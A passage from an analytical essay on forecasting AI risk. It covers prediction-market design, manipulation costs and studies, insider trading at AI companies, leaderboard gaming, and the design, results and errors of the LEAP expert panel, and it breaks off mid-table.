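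Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, match buyers with sellers as a stock exchange does. Traders on an obscure question may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and whose losses a sponsor covers. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) bases the market maker on a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, that person receives the score for the new probability and pays the score for the old one.

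The same rule works as a market in contracts. Let q_Y and q_N be the numbers of Yes and No contracts that traders hold. The cost function gives the total that they have paid in, up to a constant:

$$C = b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of a Yes contract is the rate at which C rises as q_Y rises:

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

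The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter, b. If b is small, a few trades can move the price sharply, and if it is large, even heavy trading barely moves it. Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science".

Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last probabilities. With m possible outcomes, equally likely at the start, the loss can't exceed b ln m. For a yes/no market with b = $10,000, that is $6,931. If the market opens at 10% instead, the sponsor can lose up to $23,026, which happens if traders become certain of Yes and are right. That is unlikely if 10% was a fair starting point. Hanson shows that the most the sponsor should expect to lose is b times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the starting probabilities, here $3,251.

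A sponsor could open 100 such questions for an expected cost of at most about $325,000. Markets demand less of experts because no fixed group has to keep answering, but someone still has to write and settle the questions.

### What a false signal costs

Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, the market says 10%, and b is $10,000. Somebody wants the price to read 30%. That takes 13,499 Yes contracts, which cost

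$$10{,}000 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx \$2{,}513$$

If the event happens, the contracts pay $13,499, a profit of $10,986. If not, the manipulator loses the $2,513. The expected result is

$$0.1 \times 10{,}986 - 0.9 \times 2{,}513 \approx -\$1{,}163$$

More generally, if p is the true probability and r is the false price, a manipulator who moves the price from p to r should expect to lose

$$b\left[\,p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\,\right]$$

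The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the false ones. It measures how many points a forecaster loses on average, under a logarithmic score, by reporting r when the truth is p. It is zero if r equals p and, when the gap between them is small, grows roughly with the square of the gap. In this example it is 0.1163, and multiplying by b gives $1,163.

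Anyone who knows the correct probability is 10% can expect to gain the same $1,163 by pushing the price back. If traders did this every day, holding the price at 30% for 30 days would cost the manipulator about $35,000 in expectation. If no one did, it would cost only the first $1,163. The formula gives the cost of moving the price once, so the market's resistance to manipulation also depends on how quickly other traders respond.

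Small distortions are cheap. Moving the price from 10% to 15% has an expected cost of $109. An AI company would more likely want to make a risk look smaller, and moving the price from 10% to 5% has an expected cost of $207. The company has to put up $6,931 to do this, but nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen and the company makes $541. Because understating an unlikely risk usually makes money, the manipulator's trading record may make it look skilled.

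Raising b tenfold would make each of these attacks ten times as expensive. It would also multiply the sponsor's maximum loss by ten and require honest traders to stake ten times as much to correct the price.

### Whether other traders undo manipulation

Some economists think that manipulators can make prediction market prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants to move the price towards a target the other traders don't know. The others allow for the bias they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. Uncertainty about the target creates more mistakes for informed traders to profit from, which gives them more reason to gather information. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* concludes that prices should become more accurate as more rich interests are known to want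 to distort them.

The post cites two laboratory studies in support. In one, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) offered half the traders extra money for a higher market price. Those traders bid more, but the rest changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as one without manipulators.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could stop a laboratory market from gathering information and could mislead people who relied on its prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* found that managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. An AI company could therefore reduce the influence of an unwelcome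 price just by casting doubt on it.

Rhode and Strumpf studied manipulation in real election markets. They examined two attacks on George W. Bush's 2004 re-election contract at TradeSports, an online exchange, and 3,701 betting odds from New York elections between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly. Newspapers alleged deliberate manipulation 19 times in those years. Prices mostly returned to their earlier range within days, but when the researchers included state and city races, they found that prices stayed high for longer after some attempts to push up Democrats' prices.

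Historical cases can't show what the price would have been without the attack, so one of the researchers also ran an experiment. He made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets' contracts on the 2000 presidential election, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to decide which side to buy. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a far larger test on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. They randomly assigned 817 markets to a 5-point push up, a 5-point push down or no trade. Each push cost at most the equivalent of $2. They later repeated the test with 4-point pushes in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, spending $15.72 per market on average.

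| Market | Push | What happened afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | 13 points down in 14 minutes | No significant effect after about 45 minutes |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | 44 points down in 3 minutes | No significant effect 3 minutes after it ended |
| Iowa, 2000 | 11 trades, average return up 4% in half an hour | Half gone within 2 hours, all within 12 |
| Manifold, play money | 5 points up or down | 75% remained after a week, 56% after 60 days |
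| Manifold, real money | 4 points up or down | Smaller but still visible after 6 days |

Differences between the markets probably explain most of the contrast. TradeSports handled more than $15 million on that election, whereas the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. On Manifold, prices recovered from 33% of the push within a week in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. The size of the push may matter too. A sudden 44-point fall in an election contract with no news looks suspicious, but traders may take a 5-point change as a sign that somebody has new information. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that repeated pushes of varying size would work better than their single trades.

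The Manifold results are the more relevant warning here because many of the markets in that experiment were about AI. A question about one company's safeguards will attract far fewer traders than a US presidential election. An outside estimate may help. On Manifold markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, prices reversed 47% of the push in a week, compared with 23% on the others. That difference was only weakly significant, but showing a second forecast beside the price takes little effort.

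Even a failed attempt to manipulate a market can get the manipulator the publicity they wanted. The October 2004 trades involved about $20,000 and received widespread press coverage, including in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A decision-maker can reduce the effect of such trades by using an average price over several days, but will then react more slowly to real news.

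### AI contracts on today's platforms

Trading on prediction markets has grown sharply. Rasooly and Rozzi put Polymarket's volume at about $7 billion in 2024. Parisi reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* that by September 2026 people were trading tens of billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. Those totals cover every subject, so they are little help in judging whether the price of a particular AI contract is hard to move.

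Common AI contracts are bets on when a company will release a model, which company will lead a ranking, or whether a law will pass. Manifold has a wider range of questions because its users write them, and usually settle them too. In August 2024 it had more than 2,000 open markets, compared with 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi. Its play-money prices are fairly well calibrated, with events priced near 40% happening about 40% of the time. Unpaid platforms such as Metaculus have similar questions but no trading.

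Popular contracts react to news within hours or less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the Polymarket contract on OpenAI having the top model at the end of the month fell from well over 50 cents to under 20 the same day. Thinly traded markets can't be relied on to react that quickly. The experiment's Manifold markets that had settled by July 2024 averaged only 136 trades each, and some had 13.

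The GPT-5 contract belongs to a series that settles on a leaderboard. Polymarket and Kalshi have both used the one at Arena (formerly LMArena), where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the company with the highest-rated model on the closing date wins. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the expected share of votes for it is

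$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 5-point lead wins 50.7% of comparisons, so a contract can pay out in full on a difference that no individual user would notice.

Contracts on public model rankings settle quickly and give some information about competition between companies, but they are a poor measure of danger. Visitors to the ranking sites vote for answers they like, which is little evidence of whether a model can break into a network. A model that a company withholds from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would normally not appear in the rankings.

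### Changing the outcome or the settlement source

A trader can also profit by changing the event. An employee who has bet against their company releasing a model by Friday has a reason to delay the release if they can. Similarly, someone who has bet that a cyberattack will happen could profit by carrying it out. The market price might even be accurate in these cases, because the manipulator has brought about the predicted outcome. Adding honest traders would make the problem worse by giving the manipulator more people to bet against. Position limits help, and contracts on harm should not cover events that one person could easily cause.

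People can game a market's settlement source by distorting how an event is measured without changing the event itself. On a leaderboard, people could organise votes for one model, or a company could test many versions and publish only the highest-scoring one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating will overstate that variant's true rating by about 10 points on average, which is easily enough to change the winner. More votes would reduce the error, but possibly not before a monthly contract closes.

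Traders who misunderstand the settlement rule can also distort prices. One of the Iowa contracts in 2000 paid out on the popular vote, not the Electoral College. On election night, after television networks called the presidency for Bush, the price of Bush contracts rose to nearly $1, even though it was becoming clear that Gore had won the popular vote. Traders could make the same mistake with an AI contract if its title refers to the "best AI" but its small print specifies one column of one website.

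### Insider trading at AI companies

Employees of AI companies know about launches and test results before anyone else, and some have traded on that knowledge. OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, but didn't name the person or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the internal message in which Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, disclosed the dismissal. Knibbs reported for Wired, in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*, that the data company Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events.

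In the best-documented case, 13 new Polymarket wallets staked $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to Ground News. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that employees were responsible, since outsiders also bet on rumours and one person can open many wallets. Parisi writes that employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG also allegedly used inside information to profit on prediction markets.

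Under Hanson's rule, an employee who knew that the event was coming would be tempted by a gain of $22,513 in the example market. The employee would stake $28,904 to push the price from 10% to 95%. The sponsor would pay the gain, whereas on an exchange it would come from other traders.

Employers' policies and the exchanges' own rules are the first safeguards against insider trading. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and Kalshi bans insiders from trading. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading as Trump family looks to increase* (Hong, 2026) describes Kalshi's efforts to prove that it enforces its ban.

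The main US legal tool against insider trading on prediction markets is an anti-fraud rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi. The rule covers people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. It can apply to an employee who bets on a secret launch date, but a company that trades on its own plans breaches no duty to itself, so the exchange's rules matter more in that case. Prosecutors have begun to act, and *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers one case. *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) describes how the platforms tried in June to curb insider trading under pressure from Congress. The wider legal position is unsettled, and federal and state regulators were still in dispute over prediction markets in October.

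The case for tolerating insiders is that they make prices more accurate sooner. If an employee trades two days before an announcement, the public price reflects the news two days early. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information because their bets are a "signal". In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues instead that transparent trading helps to expose insiders.

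When insiders trade, the price can reveal information that should stay secret. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes this happening with military information, and a contract on whether a lab will disclose a serious security flaw could similarly alert attackers before the flaw is fixed. Insiders also take money from outsiders, who may stop trading and leave a thinner market. An employee who plans to bet heavily on an AI incident has a reason to keep quiet about the danger until the bet is placed, and perhaps afterwards.

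Insider trading also makes manipulation easier. If traders believe that large bets from new wallets come from insiders, anyone can imitate an insider by opening new wallets and betting heavily. The Manifold results suggest that traders learn from price movements whose cause they can't see. For AI risk, the information gained probably doesn't outweigh these problems. Most of the suspected trades concern product launches, which outsiders will learn about within days, and an employee who knows about a serious danger should be able to report it without having to bet on it.

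### Why contracts on catastrophe fail

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the same problem, because money may be worth much less afterwards, or the exchange may no longer exist. Let d be the chance of disaster that traders believe in, and v the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to a dollar without one. A trader who can either hold cash or buy a Yes contract will pay at most

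$$\frac{dv}{dv + 1 - d}$$

The contract is worth about 2 cents if d is 10% and v is 0.2, but it is worth nothing if v is zero, however high d is.

Prices of long-dated contracts on unlikely events can instead stay too high. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years, and safe investments earn 5% a year. Leaving aside any effect of the event on the value of money, a No contract that pays $1 is worth 0.99/1.05⁵, or 78 cents today. A Yes price of 20 cents is far too high, but correcting it means buying No at about 80 cents, which is expected to earn less than a safe investment. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' stakes.

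Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called long-shot bias. In the New York election data, candidates priced below 30 cents almost never won. Nobody knows how large each bias is, so the ones that raise the price of a catastrophe contract may not cancel the one that lowers it. A price of 5% might mean that traders see far more than a 5% risk or hardly any.

Short, regularly renewed contracts avoid part of this. Each month, an exchange could offer a contract on whether a recognised body will report an AI-enabled attack above a stated level of damage, instead of a single contract on a catastrophe by 2031. Money is still useful after an event of that size, and traders get their stakes back within weeks. With 30 days to run and a true chance of 1%, correcting the price becomes worthwhile once Yes costs more than about 1.4 cents, compared with 22 cents for the five-year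 contract. Frequent settlement also shows much sooner which traders forecast well.

However, combining monthly prices compounds small errors. A steady monthly chance of 1% comes to 11.4% over a year, and 2% comes to 21.5%, so a long-shot bias of one cent would nearly double the annual estimate. Someone also has to judge how the smaller events relate to the catastrophe, because market prices don't show this.

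### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market that pays traders without observing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns a logarithmic score for improving on the previous forecast, measured against the final forecast instead of the actual outcome.

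Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 20% to 40%, b is $1,000, and the final forecast is 50%. The trader earns

$$1{,}000\left[0.5 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right] \approx \$203$$

If the final forecast were 10%, the trader would lose about $190. The same scheme can run as a market in contracts that pay the final probability in dollars, so a Yes contract would pay 50 cents if the final forecast were 50%.

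The final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so they should be the best-informed person available, but an early trader might mislead them. In one of the paper's examples, a trader who believes the probability is 49% would earn more by reporting 99%, because the next trader knows very little and would copy it. To prevent this, the design scores traders only against someone who arrives many steps later, after enough new evidence to outweigh the false report. The market closes at random, so traders can't know when that person will arrive.

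This could in principle cover catastrophes and questions about cause and effect that ordinary conditional markets get wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a market might show higher mortality with a health measure than without it only because governments adopt the measure when mortality is high. Similarly, a market might show more AI incidents at companies that adopt a strict safeguard if worried companies are more likely to adopt it.

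The proof that honesty pays relies on strong assumptions. Traders must be perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth. AI risk forecasters read the same system cards and AISI reports, and often each other's work. If they share a mistake, the final forecast will probably contain it, and the market will reward everyone who moved towards it. Traders could also all repeat the same number, although the rule pays them nothing for that.

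*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a self-resolving market, which pays traders based on its own final prices, is a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the real outcomes.

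Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design on real traders and named such tests as the most important next step. A cheap test would use the design to forecast AI questions that will resolve within months, such as whether a model will beat a named test network. It would pay traders without using the real outcomes, then compare the final forecasts with those outcomes.

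## Standing expert panels

The organisers of a standing panel keep a judgement current by questioning the same people repeatedly. They choose the members in advance, usually pay them, and send everyone the same questions. On forecasting platforms and in markets, people choose what to answer, so a dull question about one company's safeguards may attract nobody. Panel organisers can also tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. A change in Metaculus's Community Prediction doesn't show which of these happened.

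Many panels borrow from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Members answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons with no names attached, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and private first answers stop the first speaker from setting the range of answers for everyone else.

The main standing panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first results. At least one of the first three survey waves was completed by 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. LEAP is looser than Delphi. Panelists can edit an answer for a short time, but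 they see the group's results only after publication, and the institute may not repeat the question for a year.

### Recruitment, pay and dropout

Murphy and colleagues wanted to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists and economists, contributors to frontier models, engineers at well-funded AI companies, and staff of think tanks that work on AI. Most of the people they listed did not take part.

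| Group | People on the lists | Took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which led to another 172 invitations.

Only 7% of invitees took part, so respondents may differ from the rest. Some 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by raking, a standard polling method that reweights respondents until the panel matches the invitees on chosen characteristics. Raking cut the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the labs' share to 16%, and the headline results barely changed.

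That is reassuring about the characteristics the institute measured. But raking can't correct for a difference between the lab employees who answered and those who declined. If the people closest to unreleased models decline because of confidentiality, giving their colleagues double weight doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 each, and superforecasters receive half as much. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, earning roughly $227 an hour. The true rate is lower because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page to look something up. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and earned about $56 an hour.

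The largest loss of members came early. Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. The first figure looks slightly too high, because Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 expert respondents, 82% of everyone who took part in any of the three waves. Nine months after the first wave, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. That is about two-thirds of the original 399, some of whom had joined too late for Wave 1. This retention is unusually high for busy people, and the pay probably helps.

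### How individual answers become a panel forecast

Each wave has five or six questions. For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, they usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The institute scores each percentile with a rule that penalises errors unequally. If τ is the percentile (0.25, for example), q the forecast and x the outcome, the penalty is

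$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a panelist's 25th percentile for work hours is 9%. An outcome of 13% brings a penalty of 1 point, and an outcome of 5% brings a penalty of 3. Panelists minimise their expected penalty by honestly reporting the number they think has a 25% chance of being too high. Accuracy prizes depend on these scores, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people into extreme forecasts.

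The institute usually publishes the weighted median and also measures how much panelists differ. If each panelist i has a central estimate μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the variance of the whole panel's combined forecast is

$$\text{average of } \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{variance of } \mu_i$$

The total uncertainty in the panel's forecasts comes from the uncertainty that individual experts admit to and from the disagreement between experts. Across the first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement for 51%. Someone who consults a single expert therefore misses about half of the uncertainty, however honest that expert is. For example, the median forecast was that people would use AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts put the figure at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more.

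The choice of profession seems to matter much less. *Introducing LEAP* compares the four expert groups with one another on every question with a clear direction. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20.

For outcomes with no reliable data source, the institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date, and to score the old forecasts against that estimate. This has the same weakness as a self-resolving market, because a mistake shared by the whole panel would be scored as accurate.

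### Delay from fieldwork to publication

Fieldwork for Wave 2 ended on 15 September 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute released the results 56 days later, together with those of Waves 1 and 3. It has since become faster, publishing the main findings of Wave 8 on 2 June 2026, 22 days after fieldwork closed. Fieldwork takes about three weeks, and recent waves have opened four weeks apart. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the latest wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July.

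The institute surveys its panel monthly but plans to repeat recurring questions only once a year. With 22 days for analysis, the formula for periodic reports gives those questions an average latency of about 205 days and a worst case of 387. When an event prompts a new question, results would take about eight weeks on average, with two weeks of waiting for the next wave to open, three of fieldwork and three of analysis. Surveys of infectious-disease experts ran weekly early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so a panel can go faster if it has few questions and willing members.

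Forecasts can still become outdated within eight weeks. In Wave 8, panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would report by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The year-end forecast had therefore almost come true before readers first saw it in June. The published median also mixed people who could have known about the Mythos result with people who couldn't, so it has no single coverage date. The institute could fix that by publishing separate medians for answers from before and after such an event.

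Wave 4 went out of date in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In a comment under the post, a reader noted that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the jump in score, but the panel's forecast was for the score, and that forecast was four years too late.

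### What changed when the panel answered again

Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from 2025. Panelists predicted how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves.

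| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months of rapid AI progress, the share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, a more visible shift than the change in their average forecast. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

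Part of that movement is probably noise. People often give different numbers when they answer a hard question twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. The institute could measure this by repeating a few questions after a month in which little happened and treating the changes as a baseline. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell whether a shift of 0.2 justifies revising a risk assessment.

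In the same wave, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, assuming it did, was 2050. The institute's heading omits that condition, giving "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

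### A vote share reported as a probability

A more serious confusion of this kind affected LEAP's first report, which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, explains that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of events. Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed the problem first.

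A predicted vote share isn't the probability of winning. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway. The expected vote share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

Suppose the probability of rapid progress is 23% (p), 90% of panelists would recognise it if it happened (a), and 20% would report it falsely if it didn't (b). The expected share of panelists reporting rapid progress is then 36%. If the reported share is 23%, the same a and b imply that the probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. If instead 70% of panelists would recognise rapid progress and none would report it falsely, the same reported share implies a probability of 33%. The published number is consistent with either belief. In the first example, the best reply is the average, 36%, because the institute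 scores such answers by squared error. Under absolute error, the best reply would be 20%.

Probably few panelists worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, so the panelists may have been answering different questions.

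Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, discussed the problem with titotal, and the institute revised the report in response. By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication, it gave the result as a predicted vote share. Karger defended the question itself, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people in 2030 still disagree about whether it happened, but anyone can count votes. Karger also argued that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and still held after the correction, which titotal accepts.

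Rewording the report couldn't recover what panelists had meant, however, and the old version kept circulating. An automated summary beneath the institute's own announcement still presents the 23% as a probability. titotal recommends asking two questions, one for the panelist's own probability and one for the panel's vote. That would add a minute or two to the survey and seems well worth it. Good Judgment later complained that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 lost the nuance of the full report.

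### Forecasts of catastrophe

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, came closest to a risk assessment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) begins with an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If one occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For experts, that implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

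The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

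The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that case, and about 30% if progress is slow.

These figures are conditional, so anyone who wants a single number has to weight them by the chance of each scenario. The earlier error affects that weighting. The rapid-progress scenario contributes 0.4 percentage points to the risk by 2100 if its chance is 4%, and 3.3 points if its chance is 33%. Readers can't tell from LEAP's best-known figure on the speed of progress which chance is right.

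People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how they are asked to express them. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Experts may be less affected by format, but 0.08% is small enough that the format could influence the answer more than the panelists' knowledge does. The ratio between the scenarios is probably more reliable than either estimate, because the same people answered both questions in the same format.

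Wave 9 also included forecasts that will resolve sooner. The median expert expected reported US cybercrime losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress, or $46 billion under slow progress. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't resolve the question because both models had already been released, but anyone using the forecast to judge how readily governments would intervene needed to know about the suspension.

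### The record on AI progress

LEAP is too new to have a long record of accuracy. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts between June and October 2022 and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On the four questions about AI benchmarks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to what happened.

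| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about progress in AI, but not about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30.

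LEAP's early forecasts show the same bias. In the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2030 AI would score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder.

A low forecast can reflect the time a formal process takes as well as doubts about AI. In Wave 2, experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

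The misses on AI progress aren't independent, because most of them have the same cause, which is that AI became good at mathematics and programming faster than expected. Even so, every miss was an underestimate, so someone assessing a risk that depends on AI capabilities should treat a panel's median date as more likely to be late than early.

Across all 38 tournament questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a strong argument for a panel over a single adviser. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A panel's organisers should therefore publish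 a trend line next to each median. If the two differ, the panelists should explain why in their written reasons.

The tournament so far gives no support for relying on the most accurate panelists' views about catastrophe. Accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with forecasts of long-term risk, so the best short-range forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

### Panels that write reports

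Other standing groups write reports instead of estimating probabilities. The best known, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts.

| Panel | Members | Regular output | Faster route |
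| --- | --- | --- | --- |
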